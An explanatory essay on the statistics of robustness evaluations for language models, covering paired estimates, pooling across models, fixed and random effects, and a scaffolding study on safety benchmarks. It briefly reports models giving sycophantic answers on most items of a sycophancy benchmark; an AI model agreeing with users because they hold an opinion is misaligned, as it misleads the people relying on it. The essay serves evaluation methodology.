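# When to pool results across models in robustness evaluations, and when to analyse each model separately

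## Testing several models for robustness and combining the results

A robustness evaluation tests how much a model's results change when someone alters its input or setting in a way that should not matter. For example, a model that knows Jupiter is the largest planet should pick it whether it is option A or option D. An evaluator can check this by asking a model a few hundred multiple-choice questions, asking them again with the options shuffled, and comparing the two scores. Shuffling the options is one such alteration, called a perturbation. Others include rewording the prompt, asking for a free-text answer instead of a letter, and adding irrelevant text to the question.

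Models often fail such tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the options alone changed accuracy by 13 to 75% across a set of benchmarks.

Evaluators usually test a handful of models and then have to report on all of them. They can report each model's result separately, average the results, or count how many models' results shifted in the same direction. These methods support different claims, and the same model answers can lead to a reassuring conclusion under one method and an alarming one under another.

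### The layout of the data

The smallest unit is the item, a single question or prompt. The model answers each item twice, once without the perturbation (the baseline) and once with it. A run is one complete pass of the evaluation on one model under fixed settings. Because many models give varying answers to the same prompt, an evaluator may repeat the run. Ten runs measure a model more reliably than one, but they still count as one model. Usually all the models get the same items, so an oddly worded question can cause several of them to make mistakes at once.

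The effect is the perturbed score minus the baseline score for one model, in percentage points, with negative values meaning worse. Since the same items appear on both sides of the subtraction, an item that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, contributes nothing. Only the items that flip count. Three invented models, each with one run of 200 items, show how this works:

| Model | Baseline correct | Perturbed correct | Items lost | Items gained | Effect | 95% interval |
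|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 (80%) | 144 (72%) | 22 | 6 | −8 | −13.1 to −2.9 |
| B | 140 (70%) | 138 (69%) | 14 | 12 | −1 | −6.0 to +4.0 |
| C | 120 (60%) | 126 (63%) | 10 | 16 | +3 | −2.0 to +8.0 |

The table is already a per-model analysis, because it estimates each model's effect and uncertainty from that model's data alone. Model A got worse by more than chance flips are likely to explain. The data for models B and C are consistent with no change or a moderate change in either direction.

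Complete pooling means reporting one effect for all the models. Together, the three models gave 420 correct answers out of 600 at baseline and 408 with the perturbation. The pooled effect is therefore −2 percentage points, which differs from each model's own estimate.

Partial pooling lies between these. The evaluator still estimates an effect for each model, but draws it towards the group average, and draws harder when the model's own data are noisy. In the simplest version, the share of a model's distance from the average that survives is

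τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the model's effect (the typical size of its chance error) and τ is the between-model standard deviation, the spread of the models' true effects. In the example s is about 2.5 points. The three observed effects have a variance of 31, of which noise accounts for about 6.5, leaving roughly 24.5 for τ². About 79% of each distance therefore survives, and the estimates become −6.7, −1.2 and +2.0. If the standard errors were twice as large, only about 16% would survive, and the estimates would be −2.9, −1.8 and −1.2. Model C's gain would have turned into a loss, on the strength of what happened to the other two. (Three models are also very few from which to estimate τ, so either set of numbers is only an illustration.)

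A direction summary gives the number of models or runs that changed in the same direction, but not how much they changed. Here it would be "two of three models got worse", which counts model A's net loss of 16 items the same as model B's loss of two.

### Scaffolds as perturbations

Real data in this layout come from the scaffolding study by Gringras, a physician at Harvard. In a blog post about an earlier version of the work, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he says the study grew out of a joint exercise in late 2024. The US and UK AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre had run the same mathematics benchmark on the same model, with the same style of prompt, and got different results. They eventually traced the difference to output parsing and token limits. Gringras corrected the data after writing the post, so the figures here come from the October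 2026 version of the paper.

A scaffold is the software around a language model that determines what text the model receives, how many times it is called, which tools are available, and how the outputs are combined into a final answer. Many deployed products use a scaffold, but most published safety scores come from the bare model, which receives one prompt and returns one response. Adding a scaffold counts as a perturbation because it changes the setting but keeps the model and the question the same. Using a bare-model safety score to judge a deployed product with a scaffold assumes that this change does not affect the score. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also treat scaffolds as a variable, but they study performance, using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which lists results for models under several scaffolds.

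Scaffolds come with their own internal prompts, so this kind of comparison measures each scaffold as built and cannot separate the effect of its architecture from that of its prompt wording.

Gringras compared direct calls, the baseline, with three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, may use a tool and reads the result, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, with no access to outside information.
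- A multi-agent scaffold, in which the model drafts an answer, a second copy of the same model criticises it for safety and accuracy, and the first may revise once.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them without seeing the original question, and a final "reducer" call, which does see it, assembles the answer.

### The six models and their effects

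The study covers six models from six developers, in the versions available in February 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered items from four safety benchmarks. BBQ (800 items) tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA (817) tests for common misconceptions. A sycophancy set (500) tests whether the model agrees with an opinion because the user holds it. The fourth benchmark, 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether the model refuses the requests it should and answers the rest. For the first three, a program extracted the chosen option and compared it with an answer key. For the fourth, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the responses.

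Gringras tested six models on 2,617 items under four conditions. Each model answered each item once per condition, giving 62,808 answers, of which Gringras excluded 2,696 and analysed the remaining 60,112. The largest block of exclusions was 2,000 sycophancy responses labelled Gemini 3 Pro that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model has only one run, so the data don't directly measure how much a model's effect would change if the evaluator ran everything again.

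The table gives each model's share of safe answers with direct calls, and then its effect under each scaffold, across the benchmarks it took.

| Model | Direct calls, % safe | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
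| Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All six, pooled | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The bottom row shows complete pooling, which is the share of safe answers under the scaffold minus the share with direct calls, across all models and benchmarks. For map-reduce, this is 68.6% minus 75.9%, or −7.3 percentage points, which means about one additional unsafe answer in every 14. Each answer counts once, so models with fewer usable answers have less weight. Gemini contributes roughly 2,000 answers per condition and the others roughly 2,500 to 2,600 each, so the pooled effect differs slightly from the plain average of the six models' effects, which is −7.0.

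For map-reduce, the 95% interval around the pooled effect runs from −8.1 to −6.4. For the multi-agent scaffold, the 90% interval (−1.37 to −0.28) is more informative, because Gringras registered an equivalence margin of ±2 points before collecting the data. An equivalence margin is the largest effect that the evaluator has agreed in advance to treat as negligible. Under the usual procedure, two one-sided tests each at the 5% level, equivalence is established when the whole 90% interval falls within the margin. The multi-agent interval falls within the margin and excludes zero, so the pooled effect is distinguishable from zero but, by the study's own standard, too small to matter. The same is true of ReAct, which has a 90% interval of −1.19 to −0.30.

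All these intervals come from resampling the items. A program draws 2,617 items at random from the original 2,617, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the pooled effect from all the models' answers to the drawn items, with and without the scaffold. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval. Keeping each item's answers together preserves the pairing and narrows the interval. For the multi-agent scaffold, resampling gives −1.5 to −0.2, while a formula that treats the baseline and scaffolded answers as unrelated gives −1.8 to +0.1. Because every draw uses the same six models, the intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions but not from the choice of models.

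### Limits of the study

Gemini's row is not quite comparable with the others because it leaves out the sycophancy items, so its figures cover three benchmarks instead of four. The missing benchmark is by far the hardest, with the other five models together giving non-sycophantic answers only 33.8% of the time with direct calls. Some of Gemini's high baseline comes from this omission. The sign of its ReAct effect on the multiple-choice items also depends on how unreadable answers are scored. The effect is −1.6 points if they count as unsafe and +0.6 if they are left out.

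Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Small choices in such a pipeline can unintentionally favour a particular model. For example, in one arm of a related experiment, taking the last answer letter in a response instead of the first raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0% but barely changed the other models' accuracy. Dropping Opus from the analysis changes the pooled map-reduce effect from −7.3 to −5.6 and leaves the multi-agent effect at about −0.8, though no longer statistically significant. Because dropping Opus doesn't remove any effect the pipeline has on the other five models' scores, Gringras asks for a replication with a pipeline built on a different model.

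The map-reduce results have a more specific problem, which is that the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions. In a traced sample, option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the reducer had to match their answers to lettered options. To see how much this mattered, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and re-ran five models on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. DeepSeek had given 162 safe answers with direct calls and 101 under ordinary map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 141, recovering about 66% of the loss. Opus recovered 91%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

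Part of the map-reduce effect may therefore be a measurement artefact, because the scaffold changed the test as well as the model's working conditions. It is hard to tell how large that part is, because the repaired prompts made a separate change by telling the workers to consider the options, and the repair covered only two of the four benchmarks. Someone who deploys exactly this scaffold would still see the lower scores on these benchmarks.

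Finally, the figures in the table are already averages over benchmarks that define "safe" in four different ways. Gringras reasonably treats the benchmark-level results as primary and the combined figure as a summary index. Pooled over models, the multi-agent scaffold lowered scores on BBQ by 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1, and the total effect is small largely because these changes cancel. Map-reduce lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 19.4 points and raised them on XSTest and OR-Bench by 6.7. Even within a single benchmark, pooling can hide changes in opposite directions by different models, as it does for the sycophancy items under map-reduce.

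### The choice of headline

Even with these reservations, an evaluator has to choose which of the table's results to lead with. The multi-agent scaffold's pooled effect is well inside the 2-point margin, but the estimates for GPT-5.2, Mistral and Llama 4 all fall outside it, two of them down and one up. Under map-reduce, the pooled effect of −7.3 is close to the effects for GPT-5.2 and Mistral, less than half the size of those for DeepSeek and Opus, and opposite in sign to those for Llama 4 and Gemini. Four of six models got worse under each scaffold, although the pooled effect for map-reduce is about nine times as large as the one for multi-agent.

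## Which models a pooled result is about

Suppose an evaluator reports that the map-reduce scaffold lowers safety scores by 7 percentage points. Readers could take this as a named-model claim (for example, GPT-5.2 loses about 7 points), a tested-set claim (the six models in the scaffolding study lose about 7 points on average), or a general claim (language models, including untested ones, lose about 7 points).

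A developer putting one model into a map-reduce product needs a result for that specific model. The average across models happens to be about right for GPT-5.2, but it would mislead a developer using DeepSeek V3.2 or Llama 4. The average adds little to a model's own data unless those data are very noisy.

A buyer choosing among the six tested models also needs a separate claim about each one, because the average is the same whichever model the buyer picks.

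The tested-set claim is useful when one decision covers several models, as when a company sends requests to all six and wants to use the same scaffold for each. Even then, the average should weight each model by its share of requests. Under map-reduce, the effect is −7.0 if the six models get equal shares, but −12.2 if Opus 4.6 gets 80% of requests and Llama 4 gets 20%.

A researcher who writes "language models are sensitive to scaffolding" makes a general claim. The sentence has no list of models and no date, so readers will apply it to next year's models too. One model with a clear effect is enough to support the weaker claim that "some language models are sensitive to scaffolding".

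### Fixed and random effects

Statisticians separate the tested-set claim from the general claim by treating the models as either fixed or random. The models are fixed if the claim is about those particular models, so a repeat of the study would test the same ones. They are random if they represent a larger group, so a repeat could test others from that group. The terms have other definitions, but this one is the most useful here. The same six models can be fixed in one analysis and random in another, depending on what the evaluator wants to claim.

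The observed effect for model j is

d_j = μ + u_j + e_j

where μ is the average effect, u_j is the difference between model j's true effect and that average, and e_j is chance error. Suppose there are J models, each with standard error s, and their chance errors are unrelated. If the models are fixed, only the chance errors make the average uncertain, and its standard error is

√(s² / J)

If the models are random, the average also depends on which models the evaluator happened to test. Its standard error is then

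√((τ² + s²) / J)

where τ is the between-model standard deviation. For the invented models A, B and C, s² was about 6.5 and τ² about 24.5. The average effect is −2 points either way, but its standard error is 1.5 points with the models fixed and 3.2 with them random. Asking more questions reduces s but does nothing to τ. With unlimited questions the fixed-model standard error would fall to zero, while the random-model one would stay at about 2.9.

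One analysis can treat models and items differently, one as fixed and the other as random. Statisticians call an analysis with both kinds of effect a mixed model. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of the robustness benchmark GSM-Symbolic, describes how psychologists and linguists came to rely on mixed models. Gringras's resampled intervals in effect treat the questions as random and the models as fixed, so they support a claim about his six models on questions like the ones he used.

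### Clark's argument about words

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described an error that he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell it through a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Experimenter A believes that people do some task, such as spelling, better with nouns than with verbs. Experimenter B believes the opposite. In fact there is no difference. The argument goes like this:

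1. A wants a conclusion about all English nouns and all English verbs.
2. She picks some nouns and verbs at random and gives the same words to every participant.
3. Words vary in difficulty for reasons unrelated to their part of speech, so by luck her nouns may be easier than her verbs.
4. With enough participants, she can measure this lucky difference precisely, and her test finds it statistically significant.
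5. Her test allowed for variation among participants but assumed that any other nouns and verbs would have given the same result.
6. Her result therefore supports a conclusion about the words she used, but not about nouns and verbs in general.

Two researchers who test different words can get significant results in opposite directions. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) describes Clark's version of this example, in which each researcher treated a sample of 20 words as the whole population. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because it only makes each researcher more certain about their own words.

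The argument depends heavily on the third step, because if all words were equally hard, it would not matter which ones A picked. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to see how often tests that ignore one source of variation raise false alarms. In extreme cases the rate was at least ten times the intended one, so a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time would raise them at least half the time. They also found that tests allowing for both sources become very conservative when one of them is small, so these tests can miss real effects when the items hardly vary.

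Ball and his co-authors applied the argument to prompts. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often a word appeared in a list of 15. In 500 trials of each order, it was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when it came after. The usual margin of error for the lower score is about 4 points, but this covers only the random choice of lists. Someone who had tried a single wording would not have known how much the wording mattered. Ball and his co-authors conclude that when an experiment has other sources of variation, the usual margin is only a lower bound.

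### From words to models

The same argument applies to robustness evaluations, with models in place of words and benchmark questions in place of participants. The evaluator wants a conclusion about language models in general, but tests a fixed set of them, and these respond differently to the perturbation. Thousands of questions make the average for the tested set very precise, but the interval allows only for variation among questions. The result therefore supports a conclusion about the tested set alone, as with A's nouns and verbs.

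The scaffolding data show how two evaluators could end up like A and B. If one had tested the multi-agent scaffold only on GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and Opus 4.6, the average effect would have been −3.0 points. If the other had tested it only on DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the average would have been +1.4. Judging from the interval for all six models, the chance error on each average would be about half a point, so both results would probably be statistically significant. This is the most extreme split, but five of the ten ways to divide the six models into two groups of three give averages with opposite signs, some only narrowly.

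In A's experiment each word is either a noun or a verb, so an unusually easy noun biases the comparison. A robustness evaluation differs because each model answers both with and without the perturbation, so a generally strong model doesn't bias the comparison. According to seminar slides by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues made a related point in reply to Clark, that carefully matching the items in each condition removes much of the bias.

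Testing the same models on both sides of the comparison removes differences in their overall scores, but not differences in how they respond to the perturbation. For models, the third step of Clark's argument therefore has to be about effects, and τ measures how much these vary between models. If τ were close to zero, the choice of models would hardly matter, and six could represent many others. Under map-reduce, the observed effects range from −15.5 to +0.9, a far wider spread than chance error could explain with 2,000 or more questions per model.

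### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for benchmark questions. The document, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

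The publication reports results for 22 models on three benchmarks. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are similar, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also allow for which questions happened to be in the benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then say that one model did better on this benchmark, but not that it would do better on questions of this kind.

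NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy for test items, and extending that distinction to models is an inference. The average effect for the tested models would correspond to benchmark accuracy, and the average effect for a wider population of models would correspond to generalized accuracy. The reasoning about uncertainty carries over, since a claim about a wider group has to allow for which members the evaluator tested. It is less clear that a wider population of models exists, because it is much harder to say what counts as another model like these six than to describe and write another hard chemistry question.

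### Is there a population of models?

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what a representative sample of language models would be, and finds no clear principles for choosing one. The question arises in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because researchers often find a structure in one model and want to know whether others have it too.

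Drawing a random sample of language models requires a list of them, and nobody has one. It's also unclear whether the list should include every model anyone has trained or only those with many users, and whether ten fine-tuned copies of Llama should count as ten models or as one. In practice, evaluators pick models that they can access and afford and that readers will have heard of. Trott adds that even the full set of existing models is not a representative sample of possible ones, because research and commercial interests determine which models people build.

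The population of models also changes quickly. English has mostly the same nouns as it did in 1973, but developers replace their models within months. The scaffolding study used versions available in February 2026, and a general claim based on them may soon be about models that few people still use. Trott quotes a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues, which says that if findings mostly failed to transfer between models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that they stopped changing every year.

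These are good reasons not to describe six models as a random sample. They don't rule out generalising altogether, because other fields also work with convenience samples. Trott notes that cognitive science has long relied too much on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, and psychologists don't always select the words used in their experiments at random. But without random sampling, a general claim needs some other justification.

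One option is to give up the general claim and report only on the tested models. Researchers lose less by doing this than Clark's experimenters would have, because many people use Opus 4.6 and want to know how it behaves, while hardly anyone cares about a particular noun. However, the result becomes less useful as people stop using the tested models.

The other option is to state the assumption that the tested and untested models are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the evaluator has no reason to expect a larger or smaller effect in the untested models than in the tested ones. The evaluator doesn't need a list of all models, but has to say which untested models the assumption covers. In the scaffolding study, the assumption might be reasonable for a seventh large general-purpose model released at about the same time. It would be a poor assumption for a small model that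 runs on a phone, or for a model trained to work inside a map-reduce scaffold. It is also doubtful for the next version of Opus, which may well behave more like Opus 4.6 than like the average of the six tested models.

Trott's own experiment shows that generalising is easier to check in a narrow population of models. He used nine training runs of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research. Runs of the same size shared an architecture and training data but had different random seeds. In each model he looked for attention heads (components that move information between words) that focus on the previous token. These heads developed at about the same stage of training across runs, and at fairly similar stages across sizes, but their positions within the network were less consistent, so some findings generalised better than others even among closely matched models. However,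 few people need results that apply only to reruns of Pythia, and Trott acknowledges that most developers do not release multiple training runs.

### Two studies with few models

Researchers differ in how far they generalise from a few models. Benito-Santos and colleagues studied whether models are better at detecting sexism in English tweets than in Spanish ones. They used nine models based on three popular architectures, treated model and architecture as random effects, and described the language differences as population-level effects. They analysed the six monolingual models separately from the three multilingual ones. Because the models were so few and were chosen for their popularity, generalising to a wider population depends almost entirely on assuming that they are exchangeable with the other models in it.

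Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) were more cautious in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. Reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether information came from outside or from one's own imagination. They tested it in six models, four variants of Google's Gemma 3 and two from Meta's Llama family. In each trial, the model received either a complete word pair or just the first word, in which case it made up the second. It then had to identify where the second word came from.

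One experiment by Ranjan and colleagues is close to a robustness evaluation, because it kept the steps of the task the same and changed how the model received them. The model completed the steps either all in one reply or one at a time over four turns. Even when the prompt contained both words, the models sometimes failed to copy the second one correctly, which the researchers call a reading hallucination. Splitting the task over four turns cut the odds of this error by about 83%.

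Ranjan and colleagues got that figure from an analysis that treated the models as fixed effects. They then refitted it with the models as random effects and got the same estimate to two decimal places. In a second experiment, with 72,000 test trials, the main results kept their direction and statistical significance after a similar refit. The researchers still limited their conclusions to the six models, explaining that six are too few to estimate the variation between models precisely.

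Another reason for caution is that the refit included only a random intercept. This lets each model have its own baseline error rate but assumes that the change of format has the same effect, in log odds, on all of them. The original analysis had already adjusted for each model's baseline, so it isn't surprising that the two estimates agree.

The individual results contradict the assumption of equal effects. Splitting the task reduced reading hallucinations in five models, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, where they fell from 63.2% of trials to 10.4%. But in the standard 27-billion-parameter Gemma, they rose from zero to 14.6%. The refit therefore provides little evidence about what would happen in an untested model.

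To address that, the analysis needs a random slope, which lets the effect itself vary from model to model. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, includes one for fertility, roughly the number of pieces a model's tokenizer splits a word into. The slope was positive for some models and negative for others, so a single pooled slope averaged them towards zero.

### What each claim requires

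A claim about a named model needs an estimate of the effect for that model, an interval calculated from that model's own data, and the exact version and settings tested. Results from other models are optional. If the claim also covers how the model will behave on future runs of the evaluation, the evaluator should repeat the run.

For a claim about only the tested models, the evaluator has to list them and explain how much weight each one gets. When calculating the interval, the evaluator can treat the models as fixed, but should account for the choice of questions if the claim goes beyond the benchmark. The wording should also make clear that the result is limited to the tested models. For example, "Map-reduce lowered scores by 7 points on average across these six models" is accurate, but readers could take "map-reduce lowers models' scores by 7 points" to apply to any model.

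To make a claim about models beyond those tested, an evaluator has to describe the models it covers and argue that the tested ones are exchangeable with the rest. The analysis has to let the effect vary between models and include that variation in the interval, which is often very wide with only six models. If the evaluator can't defend exchangeability, or the interval is too wide to be useful, they can still make a claim about only the tested models.

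## Estimating each model's effect before combining

The evaluator should first estimate each model's effect separately, even when the final claim is about many models, because a fault in one model's data carries over into any summary and is much harder to spot there. In the scaffolding study, for example, nobody could have noticed the mislabelled Gemini answers from the pooled effect.

The separate effects also help show whether the evaluation measured the same thing in each model. Restoring the missing answer options to map-reduce recovered most of Opus 4.6's loss but less than half of GPT-5.2's, so an average of the two losses probably mixes different problems.

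### The paired estimate for one model

For one model, the evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the baseline score from the perturbed score for each item. The difference d_i is −1 for an item that worsened, +1 for one that improved and 0 for one that stayed the same. The effect is the average difference, d̄, and its standard error is

√( Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

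where n is the number of items.

Suppose a model answers 200 items, of which 30 worsen under the perturbation, 14 improve and 156 stay the same. The effect is (14 − 30) / 200, or −8 percentage points. The squared deviations sum to 42.7, so the standard error is about 3.3 points and the 95% interval runs from −14.4 to −1.6.

Now suppose that the evaluator had kept only the totals, 160 correct at baseline and 144 with the perturbation. They would have to treat the two sets of answers as unrelated, using

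√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as proportions. This gives a standard error of about 4.3 points and an interval from −16.3 to +0.3, which includes zero. To match the paired precision, they would need about 337 items instead of 200.

Pairing helps because a model tends to get the same items right both times. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, about 45 items would worsen and 29 would improve, compared with 30 and 14 in the example. Model A in the earlier table had the same two totals but only 22 losses and 6 gains, and its standard error was 2.6 points. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases from the totals alone, so they should keep and publish the answers to each item. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can let evaluators detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

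### Related items and repeated runs

The paired formula assumes that items are independent, but in many benchmarks they come in clusters, such as four questions about one passage or one question in four languages. A perturbation that causes an error on one question about a passage may also cause errors on the other three, so 200 clustered items carry less information than 200 independent ones.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, restates a correction by Evan Miller. Applied to the paired differences, it is

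SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (d_i − d̄)(d_j − d̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If each cluster has m items and the differences within it have correlation ρ, this multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 50 passages of four questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in the example rises from 3.3 to 4.5 points. The interval becomes −16.9 to +0.9, so the evidence for a loss is no longer clear.

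In simulations with 250 clusters, Mandujano Reyes found that the corrected standard error averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the uncorrected one, depending on cluster size and the strength of the correlation. Those figures are for a model's score, but the correction for an effect may be smaller. Subtracting the baseline removes a passage's general difficulty and leaves only the shared reaction to the perturbation.

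Sampling a model's answers adds another source of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from having a limited set of questions. Sampling alone can make many items flip between right and wrong. If a model has a 70% chance of getting an item right in each condition, it will get the item right in one and wrong in the other 42% of the time. Running the baseline twice and comparing the two runs shows how many flips happen without any perturbation.

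Both kinds of noise can matter. In *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025), four language models answered each question in a multilingual benchmark five times. The typical variation from the choice of questions was 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the model, and the variation from sampling was 0.4 to 0.8.

A paired standard error from a single run already includes both the variation between items and the randomness in the model's outputs, because both affect each observed difference. Repeated runs show how much of the noise comes from the randomness in outputs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) separates the two sources with as few as five trials per item, by fitting a distribution to the items' success rates. Repeated runs can also reveal problems that shift a whole run, such as a provider changing a model's settings overnight.

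An evaluator with ten runs per condition should replace each 0 or 1 with the share of runs in which the model got the item right, then use the same paired formula. The number of items is still 200. Treating the 2,000 answers as separate items would make the standard error too small.

### Checks before an effect enters a summary

A precise estimate can still be invalid, so the evaluator should check each model's data in several ways before including its effect in a summary. The rules for these checks should be set before the evaluator sees the effects, because it is tempting to find fault with an inconvenient result.

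A model that scores 98% at baseline can gain at most 2 points, and one that guesses on four-option questions scores about 25% and can't drop much lower. An effect near zero is weak evidence of robustness for either model. Harder items for the first model and easier items for the second would leave more room for their scores to change.

Unreadable answers can create an effect where there is none. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that earlier studies of prompt sensitivity often used rigid rules to extract answers, which marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. When language models judged the answers instead, much of the apparent sensitivity disappeared, and their judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators. A faulty extraction rule can also create a false difference between models, as happened with Llama 4's answer letters in the scaffolding study. Evaluators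 should count the unreadable answers in each condition, read a sample of them, and calculate the effect both with these answers marked wrong and with them left out.

The evaluator also has to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 items right at baseline. With the perturbation, it gets 144 right and 36 wrong, and refuses 20. The effect is −8 percentage points if refusals count as wrong, but zero if the evaluator leaves them out, because 144 of 180 is also 80%. On a safety benchmark, some refusals might be the correct response.

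Finally, the evaluator should compare how much data is missing in each condition. Timeouts and malformed output do little harm if they occur at random, but a perturbation may cause more of them on certain items, and the two scores then cover different sets of items. Without any assumption about the missing answers, the width of the range of possible effects is the sum of the two missing shares, so losing 5% in each condition leaves a range of 10 percentage points.

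If a model fails a check, the evaluator can keep it in the table with an explanation and report the summary result both with and without that model.

### A pooled null result from eight models

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional stories sway language models that are supposed to decide by fixed rules. In one scenario, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require at least 680, so the correct decision is denial. One version of the prompt added a vivid account of hardship, and another added a neutral passage of about the same length. The effect is the approval rate with the emotional story minus the approval rate with the neutral passage, so a negative value means fewer approvals, which in this scenario means fewer errors.

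Chun and Elkins used nine scenarios in education, finance and medicine, with six versions of each story and 20 repeats of every prompt. They also included a positive control, changing a fact that should alter the decision, such as raising the credit score to 700. Without this control, a model that always made the same decision would look perfectly robust, because its effect would be zero. The models responded correctly to 82.2% of these changes overall, ranging from 66.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 94.8% for DeepSeek V3.

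| Model | Responses | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,929 | −0.2 | −1.9 to +1.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1,911 | +0.7 | −1.3 to +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1,909 | +1.1 | −0.8 to +3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,885 | +1.1 | −0.5 to +2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,900 | 0.0 | −2.7 to +2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,513 | +0.8 | −0.9 to +2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,702 | −2.6 | −4.5 to −0.5 |
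| Qwen3-32B | 1,869 | +0.6 | −1.3 to +2.4 |
| All eight, pooled | 14,618 | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |

Chun and Elkins set an equivalence margin of ±3 points, and the pooled interval falls well inside it. Mistral-7B's interval does not, so the pooled result cannot establish equivalence for that model. The pooled effect also differs slightly from the average of the eight effects, which is +0.2 whether each model or each response gets equal weight. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but missing responses may have caused it by leaving a different mix of models and scenarios in each condition.

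Mistral-7B is the only model whose interval excludes zero, and it also lost more responses with the neutral passages than with the emotional stories. It gave 1,009 valid responses out of 1,080 with the emotional stories but only 946 with the neutral passages. (These counts imply losses of 6.6% and 12.4%. The paper's text gives 17.8% and 24.6%, a similar gap.) If the 63 extra missing responses had all been denials, and Mistral-7B approved about as often as the models did overall, including them would lower its neutral approval rate by about 2.2 points, which would explain most of the effect.

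Chun and Elkins calculate that the extra missing responses could shift the result by up to 5.8 points, and they reasonably call the finding suggestive. That bound covers only the excess, and allowing for every missing response would leave a range of about 19 points. Data loss for Grok 4.1 Fast was also unequal, but much less so and in the opposite direction.

#### The width of the pooled interval

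The pooled interval is the narrowest in the table, which Chun and Elkins attribute to the pooled sample size. It extends about 1.55 points either side of its centre. The unpaired formula gives the same figure for 14,618 unrelated responses, split evenly between the conditions, at the study's overall approval rate of 35.4%. That formula doesn't include the number of models, so one model with 14,618 responses and the same approval rate would get an equally narrow interval.

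The pooled interval also seems to have been calculated without pairing the responses. Among 6,734 matched pairs, the response with the emotional story was more favourable in 88 and less favourable in 106. These counts give a paired estimate of −0.3 points, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to +0.1, about a quarter as wide as the published one. Pairing may also explain why the paper has two different intervals for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.9 to +1.5 in one table and −4.5 to +3.7 in another. The wider one is about what the unpaired formula would give.

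However, the paired interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the pairs as unrelated when they come from only nine scenarios. Pooled over models, seven scenarios had effects between 0.0 and +0.4 points, and the other two had effects of −1.6 and −3.1. Repeating the same nine scenarios more times would not show how common the larger effects are.

#### Results outside the main test

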